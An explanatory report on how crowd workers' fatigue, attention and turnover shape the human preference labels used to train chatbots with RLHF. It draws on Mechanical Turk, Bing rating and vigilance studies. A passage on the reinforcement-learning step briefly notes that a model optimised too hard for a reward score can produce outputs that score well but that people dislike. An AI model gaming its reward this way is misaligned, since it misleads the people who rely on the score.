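# How worker attention and turnover affect human preference data for AI training

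## How workers' choices become a training signal

Developers of chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on the judgements of paid workers. A worker reads a request and two possible replies, then records which reply they think is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records, called preference labels, and use them to steer a model towards the kind of reply that people choose. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). What a model learns can change because workers, like anyone doing repetitive work, attend to some items more closely than to others, and because workers leave and people with other habits replace them.

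### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user has asked why bread rises. Output A correctly explains in three sentences that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which stretches the dough. Output B is four paragraphs long, with headings, but wrongly gives the gas as oxygen. A worker who reads both carefully picks A, but a tired worker may pick B because it looks more thorough. Either way, the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output.

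That entry may not capture everything the worker thought. Early RLHF work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave workers an eight-point scale from strong preference for one output to strong preference for the other. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, the developers still reduced each answer to a binary signal before training on it, so a hesitant choice and a confident one counted the same. The "chosen" label records only which output the worker thought was better, and both may be wrong.

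*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented version of the full process, which was used to build InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came shortly before ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. One careless ranking can therefore add dozens of doubtful comparisons to the data, all from the same person at the same sitting. Ouyang and colleagues also found that comparisons from a single ranking were so similar that the model overfitted when they were shuffled in as separate examples, so the team had to process each ranking as a unit.

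The next step is to fit a reward model, a language model altered to produce a single numerical score for any prompt and output. Training adjusts the model so that its scores predict the workers' choices as well as possible. The InstructGPT project used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model in training answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. InstructGPT went through this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point, because a model optimized too strongly for the score can produce outputs that score well but that people dislike. No worker checks the individual rewards. If the reward model has learned from hurried workers' choices to score headings highly, the trained model will write more headings. Developers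 can then collect new labels on the improved model's outputs and repeat the process.

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and researchers applied it to text over the next few years, mostly for summaries. InstructGPT extended it to general instructions. Workers preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on the same kind of label, without a separate reward model.

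### The Bradley–Terry formula

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a worker who compares the two outputs picks A. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, given the same prompt. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here z is r(A) − r(B), and e is a constant, about 2.718.

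Suppose the reward model gives the short, correct bread answer a score of 2.39 and the long, faulty one a score of 1.00, a gap of 1.39. Since e^(−1.39) is about 0.25, the probability is 1 / 1.25, or about 0.8, so the model predicts that four in five workers will pick A. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.39 and 100 would give the same result, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

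Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate reward scores from workers' choices. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the reward model already scores the chosen output well above the rejected one and large when it scores it well below. If the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, the loss is about 0.22 when the worker picks A and 1.61 when the worker picks B. If 80 workers out of 100 pick A, the gap with the lowest total loss is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. In practice a pair may get only one label, so the reward model has to combine evidence from many pairs through features that the outputs share, such as accuracy, tone or length.

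The formula has no term for the state of the worker. If forty workers split evenly between A and B, the fitted gap is the same whether they compared the responses carefully or clicked without reading. The formula also ignores who the worker was and when they chose, so each response gets a single score for all workers at all times. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, lists ways in which people depart from these assumptions: their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can even be circular. Developers still use the formula because it turns many choices into a number that a training algorithm can optimize.

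### Preference labels in 2026

Preference labels are now one of several training signals. For mathematics and code, developers mostly reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a similar approach for open-ended tasks, in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a reward. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two main forms of supervision where no automatic check is possible.

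Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes in unusual detail how the pieces fit together. The company trained separate specialist models for science and competitive code, for software agents, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged them. Human preferences mattered most in the helpfulness and safety part, where the reward model learned only from human preference data bought from several vendors. The company used this reward model alongside AI judges and automatic checks. The reward model reads several outputs side by side and predicts a score from 1 to 5 for each, rather than using the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward is the probability it assigns to a 5.

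The other signals limit how much the preference labels can affect training, sometimes strictly. For prompts that test whether the model follows instructions, the preference score counts only when the competing outputs tie on the instruction checks. When Microsoft AI audited a set of outputs, 87.8% of those that broke its safety policy had still received a reward model score of 3 or more, so a breach now brings the lowest possible reward whatever the other scores are. The human-trained reward model also helps correct other signals. AI judges with rubrics tended to push the model towards longer and more heavily styled answers, and Microsoft AI used the reward model, together with automatic checks, to counter this.

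Nobody outside the companies knows how typical this is. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models as unknown. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Errors in human labels therefore still reach new models, though in a system like Microsoft's they can do less harm than they could in 2022.

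### How microtask platforms work

AI developers now buy most preference labels through vendors with professional workforces, but much of the evidence on how paid online workers behave comes from older microtask platforms. Microtasks are small units of paid online work that usually take seconds or minutes. The best-known marketplace for them was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on September 30, 2026. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that it had more than 500,000 workers, who often earned a few cents per task.

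The customer on such a platform, called the requester, may be a company, a researcher or anyone else with work to hand out. The requester splits a job into small tasks and posts them as a batch. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a project to categorise 10,000 images becomes 10,000 microtasks, which hundreds of workers can work on at the same time. A requester can also give the same item to several workers and compare their answers. Workers don't have to finish a batch, and can do one item and never return, or do thousands.

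Mechanical Turk paid workers per item, once the requester had approved the work. Requesters had 30 days to approve or reject it, after which the system approved it automatically, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). A worker paid this way who halves the time spent on each item doubles their hourly wage, provided nobody notices a drop in quality. This mattered a lot to people who lived on the money, such as Kauffman (2026), who describes relying on the platform as a full-time job in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Other employers of online workers pay by the hour, which removes the direct gain from speed but doesn't reduce boredom.

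Requesters had two main defences. The first was a qualification that workers needed before they could start, either a test or a condition on past work. In its workshop notes, the research group CommunityData recommends requiring a 95% approval rate and at least 1,000 approved tasks. The second was the gold question, an item with a known answer that the requester mixes into the batch to catch workers who have stopped reading. Gold questions work better for labelling images of cars than for preference labels, because developers mostly ask for preferences where no answer is simply right. A gold question about preferences has to use a pair in which one output is plainly worse, so a worker can pass every one and still skim the pairs that are close in quality.

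### Random error, directional error and agreement

Workers' mistakes can be random or systematic, and the two kinds behave very differently as data accumulate. Random errors don't consistently favour either answer. A worker who clicks without reading the answers picks the worse one half the time. With enough labels from enough people, these errors balance out and the better answer still comes out ahead, though by a smaller margin than if every worker had read the answers.

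Directional error favours outputs with a particular feature. If tired workers lean towards the longer output, their mistakes consistently favour length, and adding more of their labels strengthens the reward model's bias towards long outputs. Lambert names several such biases that pass easily from labels into models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, flattery and outputs with better openings.

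The same habit can cause random or directional error, depending on how the software arranges the outputs. A worker who always clicks the left-hand output adds random error if the software shuffles the sides, but favors the newer model if its output always appears on the left.

Agreement, meaning how often two workers give the same label to the same item, is the usual check on quality, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a manager who relies on it alone can keep the less accurate workers. For example, two careful workers who each make the right choice 85% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 75% of pairs of outputs. Two hurried workers who always choose the longer output would agree on every pair, but if the longer output is better in 60% of pairs, they would be right only 60% of the time.

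The screened workers whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without a screening test, and that group agreed more often, at 77.3%. The second group may have been more careful, or its members may have relied on the same simple cues, and the percentages alone cannot show which. It helps to compare workers with the people who wrote the instructions. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites an early RLHF project that did this. Its workers matched the researchers on 38% of items in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. But the researchers matched one another on only 60% of a small sample, so their choices were an imprecise standard for judging the workers.

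Kaufmann and colleagues also list ways that workers' care lapses. Workers tire, settle for the first acceptable answer, press the same button repeatedly, favour whatever they read first or last, misunderstand the task, or look at another website. Any of these could affect a reward model, so it matters which cause random error, which cause directional error, and how large each effect is. When Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they knew of no study that had tried to measure how fatigue affects this kind of feedback.

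## How long crowd workers stay and who does most of the work

The harm that tired or changing workers can do to a dataset depends on how long each person works and how unevenly the work is divided among workers. Both can be measured in the logs of a commercial marketplace, which shared them with researchers on condition of anonymity. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analyses 27 million task instances from these logs, which about 69,000 workers completed between 2012 and 2016. A task instance is one page of work done by one worker, and it can hold several questions, such as whether each of ten images is inappropriate.

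The marketplace drew its workers from 139 sources, including survey sites, schemes that paid in gift cards, a small internal pool, and Mechanical Turk, which supplied only about 1,000 people. A third of the task instances the researchers categorised involved sorting items into classes or answering yes-or-no questions. Another 13% involved rating items on a scale, which is closer to preference labelling.

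For each instance, the logs included the worker's identity, location and source, the start and end times, and the answer. They didn't include pay, so we can't tell from them whether better-paid workers stayed longer. They also lacked the true answers, so Jain and colleagues used disagreement between workers as a proxy for error, along with a trust score based on each worker's results on test questions. The marketplace gave those tests before the real work began, so a high score doesn't show that a worker stayed careful afterwards.

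### Most workers leave within a day

More than half of the workers were active on only one day. The table groups workers by how many days they worked. The middle row and the averages are calculated from the study's totals.

| Days worked | Share of workers | Share of task instances | Average instances per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7% | 2.4% | about 18 |
| 2 to 10 | about 32% | about 15% | about 180 |
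| More than 10 | about 15% | 83% | about 2,100 |

Lifetimes were short even among workers who came back, and 79% of all workers had a lifetime under 100 days. The top 10% of workers by output completed more than 80% of the work.

Jain and colleagues call the people in the bottom row of the table active workers. More than 43% of them worked at least once a week on average during their lifetimes on the marketplace, and a few worked on more than 350 days. But over 90% averaged less than an hour of work per working day, and only about a thousand averaged more. About 10,000 worked less than 25 hours over the whole period.

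Those hours are an undercount. They cover only the sample of tasks that the marketplace released, and leave out any work on other platforms and the time people spend looking for work. Counting only completed tasks can also miss unpaid work. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) found that workers spent a median of 4.5 minutes a day on tasks that timed out before they could submit them, for which they received nothing.

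The abstract of the marketplace study refers to "attention spans", but the study measured how long people worked, not whether their attention declined. A worker may read every item carefully and stop after twenty minutes, or work for three hours but start skimming after ten minutes. Researchers could use the start and end times to check whether workers sped up during a session, but speed alone would not show that attention had declined, because practice also makes people faster. Jain and colleagues left the question of how workers learn for future research.

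### What the records cut off

The study's measured lifetimes can't be longer than the period the records cover, and the marketplace had regular data for only about 18 months. Suppose that every worker stayed for 400 days, and that new workers joined at a steady rate over a 540-day window. Those who joined in the last 400 days, about 74% of the workers, would still be working when the records stopped, so their recorded lifetimes would be too short. The average recorded lifetime would be roughly 250 days. The records would also miss the early part of the lifetimes of people who joined before the window opened.

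This can't explain the one-day workers, since in the example fewer than one worker in 500 would join on the final day. Sampling is a bigger problem for the 52.7% figure, because the researchers had worker records for only about 12,000 of the marketplace's 58,000 batches. Suppose the sample was a random fifth of all batches. If someone who did one batch on each of two days appears in the records at all, there is an 89% chance that they appear on only one day and look like a one-day worker. But the same sampling would also miss most people who did a single batch, so the true share of one-day workers could be higher or lower than 52.7%.

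The one-day workers' share of the work, 2.4%, is more reliable. The window and the sampling can cause errors in only one direction, by making a returning worker look like a one-day worker. If the sample was roughly random, the 2.4% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Half-lives on Mechanical Turk

Researchers who studied Mechanical Turk had no access to the platform's logs, so they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later counts how many fish in a second catch are marked. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers used each worker's identifier as the mark.

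For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months, paid five cents per response, and let each person answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. In April 2015, 2,812 people answered, and 593 of them answered again in June. The longer the gap between two samples, the fewer people appeared in both, and the rate of that decline shows how fast workers leave. The fitted half-life was 404 days, so a little under half of the workers would leave within a year. New arrivals roughly balanced the departures, so the number of workers stayed stable.

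An earlier estimate was much shorter. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, pooled 114,460 sessions from seven university laboratories and found that 26% of workers left each quarter, a half-life of about seven months. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of leaving. Stewart and colleagues estimated departures from the pool that a laboratory can reach, so a person who lost interest in psychology experiments but went on labelling images would count as gone. This definition is arguably more useful to a company that buys labels, because workers who no longer take its tasks are of little use to it even if they are still on the platform.

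Half-lives of seven or thirteen months mostly describe workers who stayed past the first weeks, so they are compatible with a marketplace where most people leave after a day. The figures come from different platforms, and the methods count different people. Difallah and colleagues compared samples whose starting dates were more than 60 days apart. Someone who worked for one day and quit could not appear in the second sample, whether the gap was three months or two years, so such people barely affect the rate of decline. A developer could therefore lose most new recruits almost at once and still keep half of the established workers for a year.

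The two studies also differ on the number of workers. The 7,300 in the earlier paper's title is the number of workers an average laboratory could reach in a quarter. Difallah and colleagues argue that the method behind this figure greatly undercounts workers because it treats them all as equally likely to take a task. If 100 enthusiasts answer every survey and 10,000 other people each answer one survey in a hundred, each survey gets about 200 respondents, and any two surveys have about 101 people in common. The standard formula multiplies the two survey sizes and divides by the overlap, which gives a population of about 400 instead of 10,100.

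Stewart and colleagues had checked for this by dropping everyone who appeared in at least 10 of the 13 quarters, and their combined estimate for the seven laboratories rose only slightly, from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that the check fails because the remaining workers still differ greatly in how active they are. The much larger estimate from their own model, which allows for these differences, supports their objection. It gave about 179,000 workers over the 28 months, but only about 2,450 available to a requester at any one time.

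### Counting effective workers

When a few people do most of the labelling, the number of names in a dataset overstates how many people's judgement it reflects. A common correction is the effective number of workers:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first worker's share of the labels, s₂ the second worker's, and so on for all n workers. If everyone labels the same amount, the result is n.

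If 100 of 1,000 workers produce 80% of the labels, and the work is spread evenly within each group, the labels are as concentrated as if about 155 workers had contributed equally. Each of the 100 heavy contributors supplies 0.8% of the labels, and each of the other 900 supplies about 0.022%. The squared shares add up to 0.0064 for the heavy group and 0.00004 for the rest, and the inverse of the total is about 155. At the same ratio, a team of 40, the size of the one that labelled data for InstructGPT, would be equivalent to about six equal contributors.

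Work is rarely spread evenly within the heavy group, which lowers the effective number of workers further. If 10 of the 100 heavy workers did half of the group's work, the effective number would fall from 155 to 56.

The formula matters for habits that a worker carries from item to item, such as a preference for long answers. If these habits vary randomly between workers, the average habit in the dataset is as unpredictable as it would be with 155 workers who each did the same amount. But random errors average out over the number of labels, so it makes little difference whether 100 or 1,000 workers provided the labels.

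For the same reason, losing one heavy contributor can shift the average label more than losing hundreds of light workers. If someone with different habits replaces a heavy contributor, 0.8% of the labels shift in the same direction. Replacing all 900 light workers affects 20% of the labels, but most of the newcomers' differences cancel. The typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of people replaced, so it is 30 × 0.022%, or about 0.67%, slightly less than the shift from replacing one heavy contributor. This assumes that the newcomers' habits are unrelated. If one-day workers all tend to skim, their errors add up across the full 20% of labels.

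Jain and colleagues studied a marketplace where the imbalance between individuals was larger than in this example. A worker with more than 10 working days did as much on average as over 100 one-day workers. Workers from some sources averaged more than 10,000 instances each, as many as over 500 one-day workers completed.

Requesters depend even more on the most active workers during busy periods. From January 2015, requesters posted about 30,000 task instances on a median day and more than 900,000 on the busiest, yet the number of workers active each week changed little. The top 10% of workers did most of the extra work. Stewart and colleagues reported that their smallest batches drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers and their largest on about 11,400. They suggest that the most active workers watch for new tasks and finish the small batches before others get to them. Higher pay did not widen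 the pool. A developer who orders labels in many small batches may therefore keep getting them from the same few people, unless the platform lets the developer cap how much each worker can do, as the marketplace in the 2017 study did.

### Tasks that workers start and abandon

All these counts cover only submitted work. Platforms don't normally show requesters the tasks that workers open and give up, so Han, Roitero and colleagues added logging code to a job on the platform Figure Eight for *All Those Wasted Hours* (2019). Workers had to judge how relevant each of eight documents was to a topic and explain each judgement. They completed the task 7,067 times and abandoned it 11,563 times. In two-thirds of the abandonments, the worker left before judging any documents, apparently after a quick look at the effort required and the pay.

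The people who left had done worse work than those who finished. Their judgements agreed with those of experts at 0.33, compared with 0.74 for the finishers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also faster, with 40% averaging under half a minute per document, compared with 15% of the finishers. But some people were in the low-scoring group because their judgements were poor, since the task included quality checks and a worker who failed them three times could not submit. The lower scores therefore don't show that people who are about to quit stop caring.

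In a separate experiment by Han and colleagues, 47% of workers abandoned a task that had six documents, paid 30 cents and included no checks. Adding a question about the topic and two documents with known answers raised this to 92%, while cutting the pay to 10 cents instead raised it only to 52%. Such checks catch errors, but they also affect who ends up in the dataset, and they may drive away careful people who dislike the risk of going unpaid. In a survey by the same team, nearly 32% of Figure Eight workers said they gave up subjective tasks because they couldn't tell how the requester would judge their answers, compared with only 1% of Mechanical Turk workers. Choosing the better of two chatbot replies is a subjective task, so this reason for leaving could affect preference data, but it clearly depends on the platform.

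### How long a session lasts

*In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, gives more recent, self-reported figures from a survey of 300 workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka, conducted between April 2022 and April 2023. All of them had taken part in at least one longitudinal study, which asks the same workers back for several sessions. Of the 547 such experiences they described, 48% had sessions of 15 minutes, 23% had sessions of half an hour, and 96% had sessions of an hour or less.

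Requesters set those lengths, so they don't show when workers would have chosen to stop. On average, Prolific workers said they would prefer sessions of less than an hour, while those on Mechanical Turk and Toloka said about two hours. Workers also explained in their own words why they had come back for a second session or would refuse to. More than half of their answers concerned the task itself, most often its pay or how interesting it was. The main reason for declining a study was its length.

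The workers also said that they had completed nearly 98% of the studies, in sharp contrast to the departure rates on the 2017 marketplace. But Soprano required Mechanical Turk workers to have completed at least 4,000 tasks and Prolific workers at least 2,000, so the survey describes people who had already stayed. They are more like the small group that does most of the work than like the crowd as a whole.

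A worker may already be tired when a 15-minute session begins. The Mechanical Turk workers in the survey were willing to spend almost three hours a day on longitudinal studies, and the Toloka workers almost four. A worker can fill that time with short jobs for several requesters, each of whom would record only a brief session.

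## How judgement changes during a session and over months

Researchers need thousands of ratings from each of many workers, all on the same kind of task, to tell whether people judge the last item of the day as they judged the first. Records of who works when are not enough. Microsoft has such ratings because it pays people around the world to rate the results of its search engine, Bing. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) used them in *The Crowd is Made of People* to look for changes in judgement over the hour, the day and the week.

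### Search ratings at Bing

Each worker saw a search query and a web page, and rated the page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. The rating had to reflect the page's authority, how recent it was and whether it was on topic. Thomas and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, in steps of 25, and analysed several hundred thousand of them. Working conditions favoured steady judgement. Microsoft paid by the hour, so workers didn't earn more by rushing. They had to read tens of pages of guidelines and pass a test, and auditors kept comparing their ratings with those of colleagues and specialists. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to hurry.

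They defined a session as a run of labels with no break of more than an hour, and found that cut-offs from 30 minutes to several hours gave similar results. To estimate the changes, they used mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that gives every worker a separate baseline. These models mainly compare each person's ratings with that person's other ratings, so the estimated effect of the afternoon isn't inflated if generous workers prefer to work then.

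Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour during a session, but they varied much more with the time of day. The last column of the table shows how many ratings out of 100 would have to move up one step to produce each difference.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Ratings moved up one step |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest hour of the day | 6.50 points (from −3.79 to +2.71) | 26 in 100 |
| Lowest and highest day of the week | 2.24 points (from −1.02 to +1.22) | 9 in 100 |
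| One more hour in the session | 1.09 points | 4 in 100 |
| One more page from a website the worker has already seen | 0.5 points | 2 in 100 |

Scores were lowest between two and six in the morning and highest from the morning to the early afternoon. The scores of two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if workers rated the old version's results before dawn and the new version's at lunchtime, the new one could score higher without being any better. The weekly pattern depended on the country. For example, American workers gave much higher ratings at weekends, and Spanish workers gave very low ones on Mondays.

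Events outside work may also affect workers' judgement. In April 2021 a Bing quality score that normally varied by about 0.1 points a day fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, mostly because of ratings from a few countries. When Microsoft collected new labels, the score went back to normal. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that some workers were tired or hungry, though they couldn't ask the workers.

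At Bing, the first rating of a session influenced the next few, an effect known as anchoring. When a worker began with "bad", the share of "bad" ratings in the rest of the session was 9% higher than usual, and the share of "perfect" ratings was 14% lower. After a first "perfect", another "perfect" was 47% more likely. The pattern held for every label except "fair", which workers seldom used. The second rating was the most likely to match the first, and matches fell to chance level some time after the tenth. A worker who was in a generous mood all day would instead have repeated high ratings throughout the session. Because the software shuffled the pages, anchoring should raise the scores in some sessions and lower them in others, which makes it mostly random error.

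Thomas and colleagues also studied workers who switch between labelling jobs, or "applications", on Microsoft's platform. Their data covered more than 300 million microtasks, done by over 100,000 workers across almost 3,000 applications. The average worker used 2.14 applications a day. For each extra application in a day, accuracy on gold questions was 0.3% lower and agreement with other workers was 0.06% lower. Someone with five applications would be only about 1.2% less accurate on gold questions than someone with one. Switching may not be the cause, because the platform can block people whose accuracy is too low, so those who do badly at one job may have to move to another.

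### Fatigue or fluency

As a session went on, Bing's workers took 0.16 seconds less on each label than on the one before, and consecutive ratings became more alike. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, or 0.013 points per label. If both figures describe the same drift, a typical worker rated about 84 pages an hour, or one every 43 seconds. If that worker kept speeding up by 0.16 seconds per label, they would be 13 seconds faster per page after an hour and would need no time at all after about 270 pages. The speed-up must level off, so 0.16 seconds can only be an average over the sessions in the data.

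Workers may speed up because they have got better at the job or because they have started to skip parts of it. A more skilled worker would give the same page the same rating in less time, while a tired one might assume the page is good enough without checking who wrote it or how old it is. Thomas and colleagues favour fatigue, because the ratings also rose and became less varied, which greater skill alone would not explain. They add that the interface may have made the buttons for good ratings easier to click.

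Fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation. The estimate of 1.09 points doesn't separate time in the session from time of day, and someone who starts at 8 a.m. is working into hours when ratings are higher regardless of session length. When Thomas and colleagues modelled the two together, the upward drift was strongest around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night people became harsher the longer they worked. If tired workers let pages through to save effort, they should do so at night as well. The analysis of sessions also had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it can't show whether the later ones were less accurate.

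Results from laboratory tasks, which have correct answers, suggest that practice can hide fatigue. In *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests* (Steinborn, Flehmig and colleagues, 2010), 100 people worked through 1,632 small problems, such as whether 4 + 5 is larger or smaller than 10. They worked at their own pace for about 50 minutes and repeated the test a week later. In the first session, the average answer time fell from 1.40 to 1.20 seconds, while errors stayed at about 2.4%. In the second, when there was less left to learn, answer times fell only from 1.07 to 1.01 seconds and errors rose from 1.4% to 1.9%. In both sessions, answer times became more variable, with more very slow answers towards the end.

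Fatigue in the first session shows up only in the uneven timing, not in the averages. A requester therefore can't conclude that workers are fresh because they speed up without making more errors. The speed-up doesn't show that they are tired either, particularly at the start. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labelling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, and treated those tweets as a separate early phase. Thomas and colleagues report how the average time per label changed at Bing, but not whether times became more erratic, which might have helped to distinguish fatigue from fluency.

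### The vigilance decrement and self-paced work

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced this in the laboratory in 1948. Observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This decline, now called the vigilance decrement, typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. One study cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* found that detections fell by 15% in half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, adds that Mackworth could reduce or remove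 the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

An observer can miss more targets for two reasons. They may lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling targets from everything else, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want more evidence before reporting a target. A stricter criterion also reduces false alarms. Klein and Feltmate conclude that the criterion often becomes stricter as a watch goes on, while the evidence for lost sensitivity is mixed. If observers hardly ever raise false alarms, that rate has no room to fall, and a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity in the statistics. Observers who stop looking for a while can also appear to have lost sensitivity.

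Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief jump, but a worker who looks away from two chatbot replies finds both still on the screen. Daydreaming slows the worker but doesn't necessarily make the judgement less accurate. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971, as Klein and Feltmate recount, that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Even in other tasks, the decrement doesn't always appear and may be easier to see in groups than in individuals, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a recent review.

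Breast cancer screening is a better comparison, because experts read the images at their own pace and doctors later find out which women had cancer. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts in England who read mammograms from more than a million women. Over up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts sped up from 74 seconds per case to 55 and still found cancers at the same rate. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, so they raised fewer false alarms.

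The order of the cases can't explain this pattern, because it also held when two experts read the same cases in opposite orders. Differences between people who choose long and short sessions can't explain it either, because it held for every session length. Thomas and colleagues don't report a similar check on session length for the Bing ratings, so some of the drift in those ratings could come from people working longer on days when they feel generous.

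A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss was less reassuring. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19%, but the number of cancers found also fell, by 5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries became more reluctant to call women back, and that this did more harm in Norway, where the experts also spent less time on each case.

The English result weakens the argument that Bing's workers did worse work because they sped up and drifted towards certain ratings. The mammogram readers did both, and their overall accuracy improved. But fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so the readers drifted towards an answer that was nearly always right. Someone comparing chatbot replies has no such answer to drift towards. The mammogram readers were also highly trained and had strong reasons to care about each case.

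Individual workers can differ greatly from the average. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which 2,571 workers each labelled 200 small images in sequence, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got sharply worse. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. This second worker passed 8 of the 10 attention checks. The researchers chose these two workers because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

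For preference labels, the difference between criterion and sensitivity is more useful than any 30-minute limit. If a worker grows more lenient and would now give both outputs five more points, they will still choose the better one. A good mood at lunchtime doesn't change the choice either, provided that the worker reads both outputs at one sitting. But a worker who loses sensitivity will choose the worse output more often, and if they fall back on an easy cue such as length, their errors will tend in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a worker's state systematically distort preference labels, and that the distortion persists in the trained model.

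### When scores shift but disagreement does not

On the marketplace described in the previous section, Jain and colleagues found that disagreement between workers was not significantly linked to the hour at which a requester issued a batch, or to whether it was issued on a weekday or a weekend. The time of issue also made no significant difference to how long the tasks took or how soon workers picked them up.

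This is consistent with the Bing results, because average scores can change while disagreement stays the same. Jain and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of pairs of workers who gave different answers to the same item. Suppose that two workers sort 100 web pages into good and bad. In the early morning they agree that 40 are good and 40 are bad, and disagree about the other 20, with each calling 10 of those good. In the afternoon, when both are more lenient, they agree that 50 are good and 30 are bad, and disagree about the other 20, again with each calling 10 of those good. Each worker's share of good ratings has risen from 50% to 60%, but disagreement is still 20%, so a requester who tracks only agreement would miss the change.

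The hour of issue is also a poor guide to when people did the work. For a typical task without worked examples, the median wait before a worker started was about an hour and three-quarters, and workers lived in many time zones, so the same batch could reach them at different local times. Jain and colleagues also combined repeated batches of the same task and used the batches' median hour, which makes the timing even less precise. Their result suggests that requesters gain little by choosing when to post a batch on a global marketplace, but it leaves open whether workers there judge differently in the middle of the night.

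### Stable accuracy over months

The longest records of individual accuracy come from image labelling on Mechanical Turk. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed three kinds of task that ran for between three and nine months. Workers described parts of an image in short phrases, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee, in the first, wrote questions and answers about images in the second, and checked whether such questions and answers were correct in the third. Hata and colleagues expected fatigue to lower quality. They compared accuracy at the start and end of each worker's time on a task, for everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

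| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues report an insignificant average drop in accuracy of 1.5%, though the change in each separate task is smaller than that, and one is a gain. Workers also took about 25% less time to check each item, down from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. This looks like fluency, since they were at least as accurate as before.

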